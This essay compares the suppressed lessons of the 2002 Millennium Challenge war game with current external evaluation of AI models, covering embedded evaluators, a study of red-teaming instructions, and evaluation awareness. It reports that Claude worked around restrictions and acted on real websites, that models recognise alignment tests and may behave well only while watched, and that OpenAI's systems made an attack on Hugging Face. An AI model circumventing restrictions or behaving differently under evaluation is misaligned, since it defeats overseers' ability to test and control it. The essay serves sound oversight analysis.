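Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's leaders. In September Kernan said that he had read it, that his analysts were weighing it with the other data, and that he wanted to go through it with Van Riper point by point. Van Riper later told Zenko that he never received any feedback. His report may have influenced the command's final report, whose admission of scripting agrees with his account. But the experiment was supposed to learn from the enemy commander, so the failure to reply to him is hard to excuse.

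Rumsfeld joked in August that Van Riper's report would "be public in about five minutes", but its release took 22 years. According to Kernan, who expected much of it to be releasable, Van Riper had classified it secret himself. Jones requested the report in 2013 and waited 11 years while five government offices reviewed it. Van Riper told him that officials could have released the same redacted version the day after it was written. The secrecy left outsiders to argue from a leaked e-mail and press briefings, though it doesn't show that anyone inside the Pentagon ignored the report.

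In August 2008, six years after the exercise, General James Mattis, who by then headed the command, ordered it to stop using and promoting effects-based operations and operational net assessment. He objected that both assumed more predictability and more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could achieve. His objection resembles Van Riper's criticism, but Mattis also had later evidence, including Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, so the order is weak evidence that Millennium Challenge changed the command's thinking. The command's closure in 2011 is even weaker evidence. Anderson and Dilegge believe the command's credibility never recovered from the exercise, but Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, proposed closing it to save money.

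### Comparisons with Iraq and Iran

According to Zenko, many participants thought the exercise resembled "Running Start", the plan then being prepared for removing Saddam Hussein. Jones reports that after the exercise Rumsfeld asked Kernan what he had learned "that we ought to apply to Iraq". Jones argues that the defeat foreshadowed the problems American forces met in the 2003 invasion and later conflicts.

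The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor match for the attack of 27 July. Iraqi forces did not sink an American fleet, and US forces reached Baghdad within about three weeks, which a supporter of rapid decisive operations could count as a success. The worst trouble came later, from an insurgency, and a missile strike on warships gave little warning of that. Van Riper's wider point, that enemies adapt and planners cannot predict them well, does fit the occupation, but it is so general that almost any difficult war would seem to confirm it.

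The U.S. Naval Institute noted in October 2002 that the scenario was set in Iran, but the enemy government behaved more like Iraq's. It thought the planners had probably chosen Iran because a war there would test naval as well as ground forces.

The 2026 conflict with Iran is a weak test of the 2002 result, partly because the two sides' weapons and plans came almost two decades after the period in the scenario. Losses among American ships would not show that the result was sound, because the simulated fleet had some of its defences switched off and sat where the Navy said it would never have put it. Van Riper could still have been right if the ships came through unharmed, since his attack depended on surprise and on a fleet that had entered the Gulf while red's forces were intact. A navy that had known about his attack for 24 years could avoid giving an enemy the same opening.

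## What the exercise is taken to show about testing AI

Writers mostly use Millennium Challenge as an example of an organisation that would not accept bad news. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *War Games Are Fake*, reporting that insiders told him the exercise was not unusual. They said that staffs design war games so that their own side wins with the official strategy, and that anyone who plays the enemy too cleverly loses his career. Hanson asks how much worse other organisations might be, since soldiers at least have their lives at stake.

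Hanson doesn't name the insiders who say that nobody may sink an aircraft carrier, and the exercise only partly supports them. Van Riper did sink one, although the control cell then ruled that it stayed afloat, and Bell, who lost it, later set up red teams of his own. The inference from armies to other organisations is also weak, because a company that misjudges its sales finds out within months, whereas an army may wait decades for a war that tests its plans. Developers who test AI for rare and severe failures are closer to the army's position, since they may learn little from experience until a failure happens, and this is a better reason than Hanson's to compare them with armies.

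In online arguments about how institutions avoid bad news, commenters have cited the refloating of the fleet. This is a poor example because live troops needed the ships, and the orders to switch off red's air defences would be a better one. Critics of the Pentagon compare operational net assessment with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a current programme that uses AI to help commanders see the whole battlefield. Their aims are similar, and the surprise of 2002 is a good reason to test the new network against an enemy who hides, but it doesn't show that the network will fail, because the technology is about two decades newer.

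### Who controls the test

The most useful part of the 2002 dispute for testing AI models is about control of the test, although none of these arguments is about AI testing. Van Riper's complaints raise four questions that apply to any adversarial test: who sets the tester's limits, who scores the result, who may publish it, and who must act on it.

AI developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic started in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some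 of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would see the unpublished material and report their conclusions. METR sent six people, who have desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

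| Question | Millennium Challenge 2002 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tester's limits? | The control cell, which ran the game for the command | Anthropic, which grants the access | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor |
| Who scores the result? | The control cell, then the command's analysts | METR | The assessors |
| Who may publish it? | The Pentagon, which took 22 years to release part of Van Riper's report | METR, though Anthropic can require redactions | The assessors, though OpenAI can seek redactions and some results must stay private |
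| Who must act on it? | The command, which did not have to answer Van Riper | Anthropic; METR cannot compel it | OpenAI; a board committee also receives Transluce's full findings |

The biggest change from 2002 is in the scoring. Red had to accept the control cell's rulings, but METR can and does disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

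An independent scorer still needs a standard to score against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about safety that others can cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public.

Anthropic's arrangement falls well short of that. The company cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove evidence from them. METR's staff spent part of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence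 they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a reasonable motive, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusions depend on judgements that readers cannot check. METR could at least say that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a list of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which outsiders did not have in 2002.

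OpenAI's terms are stricter in some respects. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may publish results only about released models, although outsiders have no other way to test the unreleased ones. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete results.

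Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable". But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

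Critics object more to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise, which seems right, though he is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

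Still, the assessors can disclose the limits on their work, which red could not do. Transluce will report what extra access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI and can also explain the conditions of their work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". METR will set its own priorities within one large training run. Goodfire's role is less like an outside evaluator's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

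The duty to act is the weakest part of these arrangements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight. Gyges (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and doubts that METR would meet the standard of independence expected of an accountant.

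METR's later disagreement about the warning threshold is some evidence against the idea that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The point about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a supervisor's powers come from law and a bank cannot withdraw them. Published criticism can still have some effect. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version in line with METR's updated review, though changing a document is much easier than delaying a model.

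### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak says that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

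These accounts do not show that OpenAI suppressed a finding. Someone can break a rule about confidential information while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce such a rule for ordinary reasons. Whichever account is right, the case matters to outside evaluators because they rely on employees who are willing to talk. George Utter, red's chief of staff in 2002, was in a similar position because the exercise director was also his boss.

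### How instructions and timing shape the findings

Limits on a tester can distort a result even when nobody intends them to. In AI red teaming, people or programs try to make a model cause harm, and someone usually tells them what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much the wording of such instructions matters. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and some did not define harm.

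The experiment used real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed one emphasised instructions for making a particular poison.

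This produced 45 sets of instructions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers used the prompts against five target models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model graded each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
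|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long instructions | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The recovery at the most specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm, more detail meant fewer successes. The effect was large on GLM-5.2, the best-guarded model, where attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general but only 5.3% when they named a specific harm. A developer who had used only the specific version would have underestimated the risk of physical harm as a whole.

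Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot show that a system is free of harms the instructions did not cover, and that readers cannot interpret a success rate without seeing the instructions. They estimate that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

The overall effect is smaller than it appears from this comparison. In the researchers' statistical model, the four features in the table explained about 6% of the variation in results, and adding the kind of harm, the source of the instructions and the target model raised this only to about 10%. The evidence on length, examples and definitions is also weaker than the evidence on specificity, because the researchers did not vary those features independently. Instructions with examples may have worked better for some other reason.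 The attackers were all AI models, and human testers might respond differently to the same wording. The main patterns held when a stronger model did the attacking.

Timing also limits what a test can catch. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does embedded evaluations, but a test of the final version does come too late to prevent harm during development. Red had a similar problem in 2002, when the control cell would not let it interfere with blue's deployment before the official start.

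### Where the comparison breaks down

Many AI tests are easy to repeat, so interference with any one of them is less serious. The command could not try its landing again under different rules, whereas Feffer and colleagues could run thousands of attacks and then repeat the work with another attacker. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

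The work of embedded evaluators is much harder to repeat. METR can examine saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest training run, but it can hardly expect OpenAI to do the whole run again. A model's past behaviour inside a company is similarly hard to reproduce, so the evaluator depends on the records the developer kept and agreed to share.

Narrow tests are sound if people report them as narrow. The scripted landing of 2002 could still show whether a commander's communications worked in flight. Transluce has said in advance that its pilot covers OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, and it has published its restrictions. A good result would be little evidence about OpenAI's security or its other safety work, but it would mislead only if someone presented it as a verdict on the whole company, which is the kind of mistake the command's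 spokesman made about Millennium Challenge.

A red team's success can also mislead, as the simulation faults behind the sinking of the fleet showed. Feffer and colleagues had a comparable problem with GLM-5.2, which they compressed heavily to run on their hardware. They warn that compression may weaken a model's safeguards, and they don't know how far their version differed from the original. They also relied on a single model to judge which attacks had worked. An outside evaluator who reports a failure should therefore show that it also occurs in the system people use, and a developer is entitled to ask for this.

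Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, for example by behaving well only until it ends. This had no real counterpart in 2002, when Blue's staff knew they were in an exercise but tried to win it much as they would a war. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that this kind of awareness affects what models do.

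A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, even if the evaluator has no restrictions. Giving testers more freedom, the obvious lesson of 2002, would therefore not solve the problem. Evidence from ordinary use is likely to help more, so Apollo's plan to look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models seems well chosen. Transluce will also be able to read models' raw chains of thought, the working text they produce before an answer, where signs that they suspect a test may appear.

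A finding can also lead a developer to restrict its later tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This response was far more concrete than the one Van Riper got from the command.

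Evaluations without a live connection are probably also less informative, because evaluators cannot see how the model would treat a real website, and the model may find a simulated one easier to recognise as a test. The ban on chemical weapons in 2002 limited that exercise in a similar way, but the reason for it was a tight timetable. Anthropic had a better reason, because its tests were affecting people who had never agreed to take part. An evaluator who later reads that Claude left outside websites alone will need to know whether it could reach any.
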